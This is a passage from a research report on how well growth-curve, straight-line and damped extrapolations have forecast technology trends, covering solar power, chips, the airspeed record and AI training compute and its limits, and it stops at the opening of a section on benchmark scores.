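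The problem goes away when the ceiling is known in advance, as with a score that cannot exceed 100%. It also eases once growth has visibly slowed. Sandberg, Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that S-curves fitted to time series tend to predict the future poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. The S-curve that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits to METR's data has this weakness unless the inflection point has already passed.

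Standard ways of fitting S-curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling, as Wagenvoort (2026) found in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on energy technologies. This bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve, and the estimates vary widely around their low average. The estimates of the growth rate and the noise are nearly unbiased, so Wagenvoort used them to simulate series, measured how far the fitted ceilings fell short of the true ones, and corrected the real estimate by that amount. After the correction, the data on solar power and electric cars pointed to sustained growth.

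A forecaster who fits an S-curve to an exponential series and finds a ceiling just ahead should be suspicious, because standard fitting can produce that result even when the real ceiling is much higher.

### How growth curves have done in tests

Growth curves can still forecast well when the data are informative enough. Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, compared 17 of them on 25 series of telephone penetration from 15 countries. They fitted each curve to 20 years of data and tested it on the following 10 or 11, a far longer horizon than in the M-Competitions. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and a "local" version of the logistic were significantly more accurate than more elaborate models such as the extended logistic. Extra parameters make a curve more flexible, but they are even harder than the ceiling to estimate from part of the curve.

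Telephone penetration is a favourable case for curves that level off, since a country needs only so many telephones per person. The comparison included only growth curves, so it doesn't show that any of them would beat a damped trend or a straight line on a log scale.

Choosing the right curve is also difficult. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. On simulated data, where they knew the true answer, they found it easier to identify the right class than the best model, so they combined the forecasts of several models. Combining forecasts reduces the risk of picking one bad curve, but it can't recover information about the ceiling that the data don't contain.

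That information can come from other technologies. Wagenvoort assembled 120 historical growth curves and found that they were systematically lopsided, unlike the logistic, which is symmetric around its inflection point. An asymmetric curve with one shape for all technologies fitted held-out data better than the logistic did. Wagenvoort used these regularities to build a forecasting method whose probability ranges were well calibrated.

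For solar power it gives a median of roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, about as much useful energy as the world consumes today. The 90% interval runs from 13 to 470, a 36-fold range, so an honest S-curve forecast can be very uncertain even when it is based on 120 precedents. Wagenvoort kept only series that covered a complete S-curve, which means every technology in the collection had already levelled off. The collection therefore can't be used to estimate how often growth continues past the point where a forecaster would have expected it to end.

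## How have straight extrapolations of technology trends fared?

Straight lines on a logarithmic scale have forecast the costs of improving technologies fairly well. In the most detailed hindcast, the forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that costs fell only slightly more slowly than forecast. But this hindcast left out technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, so it is weak evidence of how often trends stop. The rapid rise of both processor clock speeds and the airspeed record ended, and a straight extrapolation of either would eventually have been far too high.

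### Hindcasts across many technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas for how the inflation-adjusted cost of a product falls. They had data on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years for each. One formula was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. In Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. With $c$ as the cost, $t$ as time and $x$ as cumulative production, the two are

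$$\text{Moore: } c = c_0\,e^{-rt} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } c = B\,x^{-w}$$

The other four were a lagged version of Wright's law, a law in which only annual production matters, and two combinations.

At each past date, Nagy and colleagues fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. The choice of formula mattered little, because differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas.

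Wright's law also had an advantage, because it forecasts the cost at a given level of production. A real forecaster would have to predict the production too.

The two laws perform alike because production of most technologies has grown roughly exponentially. If $x = x_0 e^{gt}$, then $e^{-rt}$ equals $(x/x_0)^{-r/g}$, so Moore's law becomes Wright's law with $w = r/g$. Nagy and colleagues found that this relation held closely across their data. One law's forecasts therefore cannot be used to check the other's. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

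Wright's law and a straight extrapolation over time give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. If cumulative production used to double every two years and now doubles every four, cost falls half as fast per year under Wright's law. This is a kind of damping, but the slowdown comes from production, which a forecaster can observe, whereas a damping factor slows every series.

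### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, the model behind the robust trend for telephone circuits. Each year the log cost $y$ changes by a drift $\mu$, which is negative when costs fall, plus noise with standard deviation $K$. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last $n$ yearly changes and extends it from the latest observation:

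$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t + h\,\hat{\mu}$$

The error has two parts, the accumulated noise of the next $h$ years and $h$ times the error in the drift. The noise contributes a variance of $hK^2$. An average of $n$ independent changes has a variance of $K^2/n$, and multiplying the drift by $h$ multiplies its variance by $h^2$. The mean squared error is therefore

$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{n}\right)$$

A longer record reduces only the second term, which is larger than the first when the forecast horizon exceeds the length of the record. $K$ is also unknown, so Farmer and Lafond measured errors relative to an estimate of it, which multiplies the expected squared error by $(n-1)/(n-3)$.

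Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes so that they could make many forecasts, 6,391 in all, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could account for the excess by assuming that neighbouring yearly changes are positively correlated, so that a year of faster than average improvement tends to follow another.

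Forecasts based on longer records had smaller errors, up to the 16 yearly changes tested in detail. If rates of improvement had drifted a lot, old data would eventually have made the forecasts worse, so this is evidence that the rates were fairly stable. But the bias in forecasts beyond 11 years suggests some slowing, though far fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

An unbiased forecast can still have a larger typical error than a damped one. Suppose costs really fall by 0.10 a year in logarithms and $K$ is 0.15, which are Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar modules. Ten years ahead, a damping factor of 0.9 projects 5.9 years' worth of the fall, so it is too high by 0.41 on average. It also carries forward less of the error in the drift. Ignoring the correlation between years, the typical errors in log cost are:

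| Yearly changes in the record | Straight line | Damped, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 33 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

An error of 0.54 means the forecast is off by a factor of about 1.7. Even though the trend never fades, damping improves forecasts based on five yearly changes, because the drift is measured so poorly, but makes them worse when they are based on 33.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the fastest-improving technologies were also the noisiest. The noise, $K$, rose by about 0.76 for every unit of extra yearly improvement, so a steep trend isn't necessarily easier to measure, relative to its size, than a shallow one.

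A forecast for solar modules, based on all 33 yearly price changes, had prices continuing to fall by about 10% a year from 82 cents a watt in 2013, which implies about 27 cents in 2024. Modules sold for around 10 cents that year, partly because of overcapacity in China. That price was inside the forecast's 95% interval. A forecast with a damping factor of 0.9 would have been further off, at 44 cents.

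### Newer tests on energy technologies

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied Wright's law, with error bars, to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). They made forecasts from a series of past dates, and most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% intervals. Electrolyser costs were harder to forecast because the data covered a short period and were volatile. The forecasts used the actual later deployment, so they tested only the link from deployment to cost.

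Way and colleagues also looked at 2,905 projections of solar costs from the large energy and economic models that inform climate policy. On average, the projected fall in the investment cost of solar systems was 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and no projection was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, which leaves 20% of the original cost after ten years, compared with 77% at the average projected rate.

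Many of the models also used Wright's law, but with added limits on how fast solar could spread and how cheap it could become. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these assumed minimums. The modellers added the limits because a model that minimises the cost of the energy system may otherwise deploy solar implausibly fast. But the limits always pushed the projections in the same direction, and Way and colleagues knew of no evidence for the cost minimums.

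More recent work has not found a clear end to the growth of solar power. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, re-examined models that had forecast limits to the growth of solar and wind, and found many of the results too fragile to trust. Neither technology had departed significantly from exponential growth. Baumgärtner expected solar to keep getting cheaper but thought the cost of wind might soon reach a floor. Wagenvoort's solar forecast for 2050 is likewise above nearly all the scenarios in the latest major international climate assessment, while the median forecast for wind, about 5 petawatt-hours a year, is below many of them.

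### The solar outlooks

Every year the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the *World Energy Outlook*, with scenarios for the coming decades. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares one of the main scenarios with actual solar installations. Each new outlook started from the latest, higher figure and then showed yearly installations staying roughly level. This amounts to repeating a no-change forecast while installations kept growing.

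The International Energy Agency's 2018 outlook projected that annual solar installations would decline to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed about 98 GW in 2017, about 135 GW in 2020 and about 600 GW in 2024.

The IEA says critics misunderstand the outlook. It told the broadcaster DW that the outlook contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies, and that it publishes a separate five-year forecast for renewables. This is a fair point about the main scenario, which holds policy fixed. If governments keep adding support for solar power, that scenario will come out too low even if the model behind it is right.

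Policy can't explain everything, though, because scenarios with stronger climate policies were also too low. The Energy Watch Group, a campaigning research network, objected in 2015 that solar investment costs had already fallen to the levels the outlook assumed for 2025 to 2040 (pv magazine, *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO*, 2015).

Analysts who did intend to forecast made the same mistake. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, a level the industry passed in 2020. Also in 2019, BloombergNEF forecast 124 to 157 GW of installations for 2021, and it later raised that range to 160 to 209 GW.

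Straight extrapolation has also failed in the other direction, by overestimating the growth of solar energy. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy use had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013 and that, at this rate, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of electricity, and a smaller share of all energy. Solar output grew about fifteenfold from 2013 to 2024, which is 28% a year rather than 42.5%. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

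### Clock speeds and transistor counts

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at 0.74 megahertz and had about 2,300 transistors. Its fastest Pentium 4 in 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) and had 125 million. Clock speed had doubled every 2.7 years on average and the transistor count every 2.1 years. Over the next twenty years, the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts, while the transistor count kept growing. One of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip of 2024 has 104 billion transistors.

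Clock speeds stalled because of heat. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

$$C\,V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension by a factor $k$ and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls by $k$, so even if the clock runs $k$ times faster, each transistor uses only $1/k^2$ as much power. As $k^2$ times more transistors fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

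By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. At a constant voltage, the same shrinking and speeding up leaves the power per transistor unchanged and multiplies the heat per square millimetre by $k^2$. Chipmakers therefore held clock speeds nearly steady and used the extra transistors for more processor cores.

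Nothing similar stopped transistor counts from growing, partly because engineers kept replacing techniques that could no longer be improved. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on computing for genetics, describes the steady exponential improvement in chips as many S-curves on top of one another, each from a different innovation. The industry also used Moore's law to plan its research, which helped keep the trend regular.

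### The airspeed record

The airspeed record also rose through a series of S-curves. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes three or four generations of engines, from propellers to jets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. Among aircraft without rocket engines, a propeller plane held the record in 1939 at 755 km/h, and a jet held it in 1965 at about 3,330 km/h. The SR-71 spy plane raised it to 3,530 km/h in 1976, which is still the record.

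At that speed, air heats an aircraft's skin to several hundred degrees, so the SR-71 needed a titanium body, and ordinary jet engines work poorly with the hot, fast air coming in. This made going faster very expensive but still possible, as the X-15 rocket plane had shown by reaching about 7,270 km/h in 1967. According to the essay, the record stopped rising because of economics and regulation as well as engineering, and nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

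### What damping would have done

The forecasts in the table extend each series' average growth rate before the starting date on a logarithmic scale, first without damping and then with a damping factor of 0.9 a year. The averages cover 2010 to 2017 for solar installations, 1983 to 2013 for solar electricity, 1971 to 2004 for chips and 1939 to 1965 for airspeed.

| Series | Straight | Damped | No-change | Actual |
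|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar installations a year, 2017 to 2024 | 565 GW | 317 GW | 98 GW | about 600 GW |
| Solar electricity, 2013 to 2024 (terawatt-hours) | 6,900 | 1,250 | 140 | about 2,100 |
| Transistors, 2004 to 2024 | 93 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.125 billion | 104 billion |
| Clock speed, 2004 to 2024 | 670 GHz | 29 GHz | 3.8 GHz | about 6 GHz |
| Airspeed record, 1965 to 2024 | 97,000 km/h | 5,560 km/h | 3,330 km/h | 3,530 km/h |

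The transistor comparison makes the straight line look slightly more accurate than it should, because Nvidia's chip is several times larger than a Pentium 4, but a damped forecast would still have been badly wrong. Damping is also less accurate than the straight line for solar installations, where it gives about half the actual figure. It is more accurate for solar electricity, because growth slowed without stopping. Whether damping helps on solar power therefore depends on the measure and the starting date, but the no-change forecast is far too low on both measures.

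For clock speed and airspeed, damping avoids most of the huge error from straight extrapolation. But the damped forecast for clock speed is still almost five times too high, and the no-change forecast is more accurate than the damped one on both series. Damping reduces the error on these two series only because it projects less growth for every series.

Damping would not have predicted when the trends would break. Intel's fastest processor in 1994 ran at 0.1 GHz. Extending the growth rate since 1971 by ten years gives about 0.84 GHz for 2004, and a damping factor of 0.9 lowers that to 0.35 GHz. The actual speed was 3.8 GHz, because growth had sped up. So a forecaster who damped the clock-speed trend would have done worse than one who didn't, until the trend stalled. Fitting the damping factor in 2004 might not have helped either, since the data contained no slowdown.

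Astral Codex Ten suggests applying Lindy's law to trends that nobody understands. Under this rule, a trend should last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that is $a$ years old has an $a/(a+s)$ chance of lasting at least another $s$ years. For AI, counting from 2019, this gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

In McKenzie and Gardner's theory of damping, a trend has the same chance of ending every year. Under Lindy's law, that chance falls with age. A nine-year-old trend has a 90% chance of lasting another year and a 33-year-old trend has a 97% chance, so older trends are damped less. Averaged over the possible endings, a 33-year-old trend should deliver about 15 years' worth of growth in the next 20. For clock speeds in 2004, this gives a 20-year forecast of about 200 GHz. A long record is some evidence that a trend will last, but in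 this case it was much less useful than knowing about the heat problem.

### Which trends get into the data

The five series in the table are well known because of how they turned out, so an average over them would not be evidence of which method is best. The large hindcasts have a milder version of the same problem.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and cane sugar. They judged this on the whole record, including the years they then forecast, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A product that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten would probably have been removed, along with the bad forecasts made at its turning point. Their results barely changed when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, but this check could not reveal a bias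 that all of the remaining ones shared.

Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. The finding of no bias up to 11 years applies to technologies that improved over their whole record, and a forecaster doesn't yet know whether theirs will be one of them.

In the 1970s, nuclear power's output was growing about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have grown more recently. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that a forecast made in 1980 from output alone would have been far too optimistic. But nuclear power's costs were not falling, so a forecaster who also looked at costs would have had a reason to doubt the trend.

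*Metric selection bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises writers who treat the slowdown of Moore's law as a sign of general stagnation. It argues that they chose Moore's law for its extraordinary success, not at random from the many possible measures of progress. For the same reason, the law's long survival is weak evidence that other exponentials will last. Wagenvoort's growth curves, all of which had levelled off, have the opposite bias. In a fairer hindcast, researchers would choose technologies using only what people knew at each starting date, and keep following the ones that stopped improving.

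## Would damping have improved forecasts of AI training compute?

Damping would have greatly improved a forecast made in 2018. The trend OpenAI published that year implied that the compute used in the largest training run would grow 205,000-fold over five years, and it actually grew about 2,400-fold. But much of that error came from OpenAI's choice of models to measure. With better estimates of past growth, damping would have improved some forecasts and worsened others.

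### How researchers estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers often don't publish it, so Epoch AI has to estimate many of the figures in its database (*Estimation*).

For a language model, the usual rule is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they achieved, which is often a guess. One calculation for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft, assumed a third of peak speed and came to 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while Epoch AI lists 1.1 × 10²³. When compute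 grows fivefold a year, a factor of two amounts to about five months of growth.

### From 3.4 months to about six

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. It rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. Doubling every two years, roughly the pace before 2012, would have given only a sevenfold increase. A forecast based on that older trend would have been far too low, and damping would have lowered it further.

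In 2022, Epoch AI estimated much lower growth, about fourfold a year since 2010, or a doubling every six months. In 2024, with three times as many estimates, it found growth of 4.1-fold a year for all notable models and 5.3-fold for frontier models, those among the ten largest when they came out. It recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of recent growth.

Some of the difference from OpenAI's figure comes from the sample. OpenAI fitted its trend to 15 systems. The largest, AlphaGo Zero, was unusual because it learned by playing against itself and used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI left it and a related system out of its preferred frontier trend because they make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Frontier growth since 2018 is 4.2-fold a year without them, compared with 3.3-fold if they are included.

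Even the figure for AlphaGo Zero is uncertain. A later list from Epoch AI puts it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about 1,400 times the figure for AlexNet. The estimates may differ because only some include the compute used for the simulated games.

Part of the slowdown was real. When Epoch AI resampled its frontier data 1,000 times, a trend that changed slope around 2018 fitted better than a single exponential every time, with or without the AlphaGo systems. In the data for all notable models, it found no clear change in slope. Frontier compute grew 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020. On a logarithmic scale, the drop from 11.5 to 6.9 is about half the drop from 11.5 to 4.2, so very roughly half of the apparent slowdown reflects how models were chosen and measured. The split is only approximate because the 6.9 figure includes two years after the slowdown began.

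Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more machines, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Language models later went through a similar catch-up. Their compute grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but growth for the largest ones slowed to about fivefold a year around 2020, when they reached the size of the biggest models of any kind. A forecaster who extended the catch-up rate would have overestimated later compute, even though growth at the overall frontier had not slowed at that point.

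### A hindcast from 2018

The largest model on Epoch AI's list in May 2018 was the image-recognition network ResNeXt-101, trained with 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table shows how many times larger the biggest run would have become under each forecast, with damping factors applied yearly. The last row uses GPT-3, GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 3, the largest known runs as of the end of May 2020, 2023 and 2025.

| Multiple of May 2018 level | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
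|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, doubling every 3.4 months | 133 | 205,000 | 27 million |
| Same, damped with φ = 0.9 | 66 | 8,200 | 97,000 |
| Same, damped with φ = 0.8 | 34 | 720 | 2,300 |
| Straight, 4.5-fold a year | 20 | 1,850 | 37,000 |
| Largest known run | 36 | 2,400 | 40,000 |

The straight extrapolation of OpenAI's trend is 85 times too high after five years and 680 times too high after seven. Damping with φ = 0.9 reduces these errors to 3.4 times and 2.4 times too high. With φ = 0.8, the forecast is almost exactly right after two years but about 18 times too low after seven. This damping factor implies a ceiling of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 3 had already passed by then.

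The forecast of 4.5-fold growth is the most accurate from the fifth year on, but nobody could have made it with confidence in 2018, because the rate comes from data that include the years being forecast.

A fairer comparison would use only models released by May 2018. On Epoch AI's list, training compute grew 5.8-fold a year from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, though a rate based on two models is crude. Extending that growth at a constant rate gives a 6,600-fold increase after five years, 2.7 times too high, and 223,000-fold after seven, 5.5 times too high. Damping it with φ = 0.9 gives 650-fold and 3,900-fold, which are 3.7 and 10 times too low. With φ = 0.95, both forecasts would have been within a factor of two. So the forecast needed less damping when past growth was measured better, and most of the usual textbook range would have damped growth too much.

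The starting value matters just as much. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute rose only about 150-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, five and a half years later, so a forecast starting from AlphaGo Zero would have been six times too high even with φ = 0.8.

A forecaster in 2018 also had an economic reason to doubt that the trend would continue. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined what would follow if it continued. If chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year, 11.5-fold annual growth in compute requires spending to rise almost ninefold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would be followed by one costing about $54 billion in 2023. A forecaster could have used this calculation to rule out the straight line, but not to choose a value of φ.

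### The same test from 2020

By the time of GPT-3's release in May 2020, the data supported two quite different growth rates. Using only earlier models, Epoch AI found 6.9-fold growth a year at the frontier and 3.2-fold for all notable models. Starting from GPT-3, these give the following forecasts for the dates on which OpenAI released GPT-4 and xAI released Grok 4:

| FLOP | March 2023 | July 2025 |
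|---|---|---|
| Frontier rate, straight | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Frontier rate, φ = 0.9 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| All-models rate, straight | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| All-models rate, φ = 0.9 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Actual | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

Damping the frontier growth rate gives very accurate forecasts for both dates, while extending it without damping gives a forecast 12 times too high by 2025. Damping the growth rate for all models would have made the forecast worse, about 20 times too low instead of four times. Averaging the two rates on a logarithmic scale gives growth of 4.7-fold a year, and extending that without damping gives 8.5 × 10²⁶ for July 2025, less than twice the actual figure.

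In its own check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 and found that growth of 4 to 5 times a year predicted the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra well. The rate describes the period well, but this is a weak test of forecasting because the rate was estimated partly from those same models.

### Has growth slowed since?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. On these figures, growth at the frontier has held steady since the slowdown of 2018.

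There is little data for the past year, however. In mid-2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4, from July 2025. Another year of fivefold growth would have meant a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run may well have happened without becoming public, because developers disclose little about their newest models. Or developers may have spent the compute differently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to a huge run. It also notes that Grok 4, despite its size, was not clearly better than smaller rivals. If companies have shifted compute to experiments, the largest run could stop growing while the total compute used for AI research kept growing.

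A company's available compute is easier to track. Analysts measure it in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's disclosures that the company had about 100,000 at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its compute therefore grew roughly fourfold a year.

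The world's total AI computing capacity is growing more slowly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It roughly tripled in 2025, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest year's growth at 2.6-fold, though these figures may not all measure capacity in the same way. Growth in new additions has clearly slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

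If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too, because recent additions will make up most of it. So growth in total compute was already slowing by late 2026, but toward a lower exponential rate, and there is no sign in these data of growth falling to zero.

### What the growth consists of

Training compute is a product of four quantities:

$$\text{compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{length of run}$$

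Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips used to train frontier models has grown 1.69-fold a year since 2018, the length of training runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Their product is about 3.6-fold a year, a little below the 4.17-fold growth in compute itself, mainly because different models are missing different figures. The share of peak speed that chips achieved rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with data on it.

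The same growth in compute can be split into growth in spending and growth in chip performance per dollar. Since 2023, according to Epoch AI, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year, which together imply that compute grew about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49). In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Spending has therefore become more important to the trend, and it is the part most likely to run into an economic limit.

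A damping factor for total compute says nothing about which part will slow. The parts face different limits, which they may reach years apart.

### Time

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are wasteful, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and finish sooner. It finds that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and projects that they will reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

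If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, fivefold growth would drop to about 3.6-fold and stay there, whereas a damped trend with φ = 0.9 would keep reducing the growth rate every year. Developers could also buy more chips to compensate, so the drop might not appear in total compute.

### Chips, memory and power

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip output in 2025 more than the supply of processor dies did. Advanced packaging joins the parts of an AI chip, and high-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside the processor. Suppliers can build more factories for both, so the shortages limit how fast output can grow but don't set a fixed ceiling.

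AI's electricity use could similarly keep growing at recent rates for a few years, but hardly for ten. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that 12 would mean growing 2.5-fold a year. Worldwide, AI draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Four doublings from 30 gigawatts would bring that to 480, close to the average electricity use of the entire United States.

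A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so outsiders can see some of the growth in computing power coming. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. In November 2026 the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta plans to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028, which would slow growth to about 2.2-fold a year. Actual growth could be faster if companies announce or speed up other projects, or slower if sites open late.

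These sites could support larger runs. Assuming that each H100 equivalent has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of it, Colossus 2 could do almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, nine times Grok 4's total. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, a run in January 2028 would need about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take all of Hyperion seven months. A single site could just about sustain the trend until then, if its owner used it for nothing else. After that, developers would need to spread runs over several sites or accept slower growth.

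They also have to serve customers. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Chips used to serve paying users are not available for training, although the revenue from those users helps pay for more chips.

### Capital

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies had been raising their investment by about 70% a year. Another five years at that pace would multiply it by 14 and bring it above a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI found that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on track to invest more than their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors.

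Revenue has so far grown fast enough to make such investment plausible. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

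The leading developers' compute can also grow faster than the world's total for a while if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that their compute can grow only as fast as the total, and fourfold annual growth would require investment to more than double every year from a base of around $1 trillion.

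Epoch AI's analysts weigh this differently. *Trends in AI* describes the growth in compute as likely to continue through 2030, while the analysis of developers' shares calls it unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon." Faster economic growth from AI would be one such change.

### A slower exponential or a stop

None of these limits is a strong reason to expect growth to stop suddenly in the next year or two, when much of it will come from sites already being built. Over about five years, a slowdown is more likely than not, because fivefold growth needs both longer training runs and spending that rises far faster than the economy.

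Even if investors suddenly stopped increasing their spending, growth in total compute would slow gradually. Suppose the total has just tripled in a year, annual spending then stays flat, chips improve by 40% a year for the same money, and no old chips retire. The total grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and its annual growth then approaches 1.4-fold. This resembles a damped trend, except that the total keeps growing at a steady rate instead of levelling off. A collapse in spending would cut growth more, and a developer that lost its funding could stop making larger models immediately.

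A forecast for the largest training runs could therefore let growth fade from fivefold a year towards the 2.5-fold growth in new chip capacity. If growth slowed to that rate over four years, φ would be about 0.87 a year, and the largest run would grow about 100-fold over the period, compared with 625-fold if growth stayed at fivefold a year. Applying the same φ after that would make growth keep fading towards zero, and neither chip supply nor capital gives a reason to expect that as long as chips keep improving.

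## How well have AI benchmark scores been forecast?

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high. The worst errors came in 2022, and forecasts for 2025 were much closer. A percentage score has to level off near 100%, so a forecast that it will flatten may be right even if the ability behind it keeps rising steadily.

### Why a percentage score flattens

Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, and a benchmark has a few very easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. The score rises slowly while the model can answer only the easy questions, quickly as it starts to answer the medium ones, and slowly again when only the hard ones are left.

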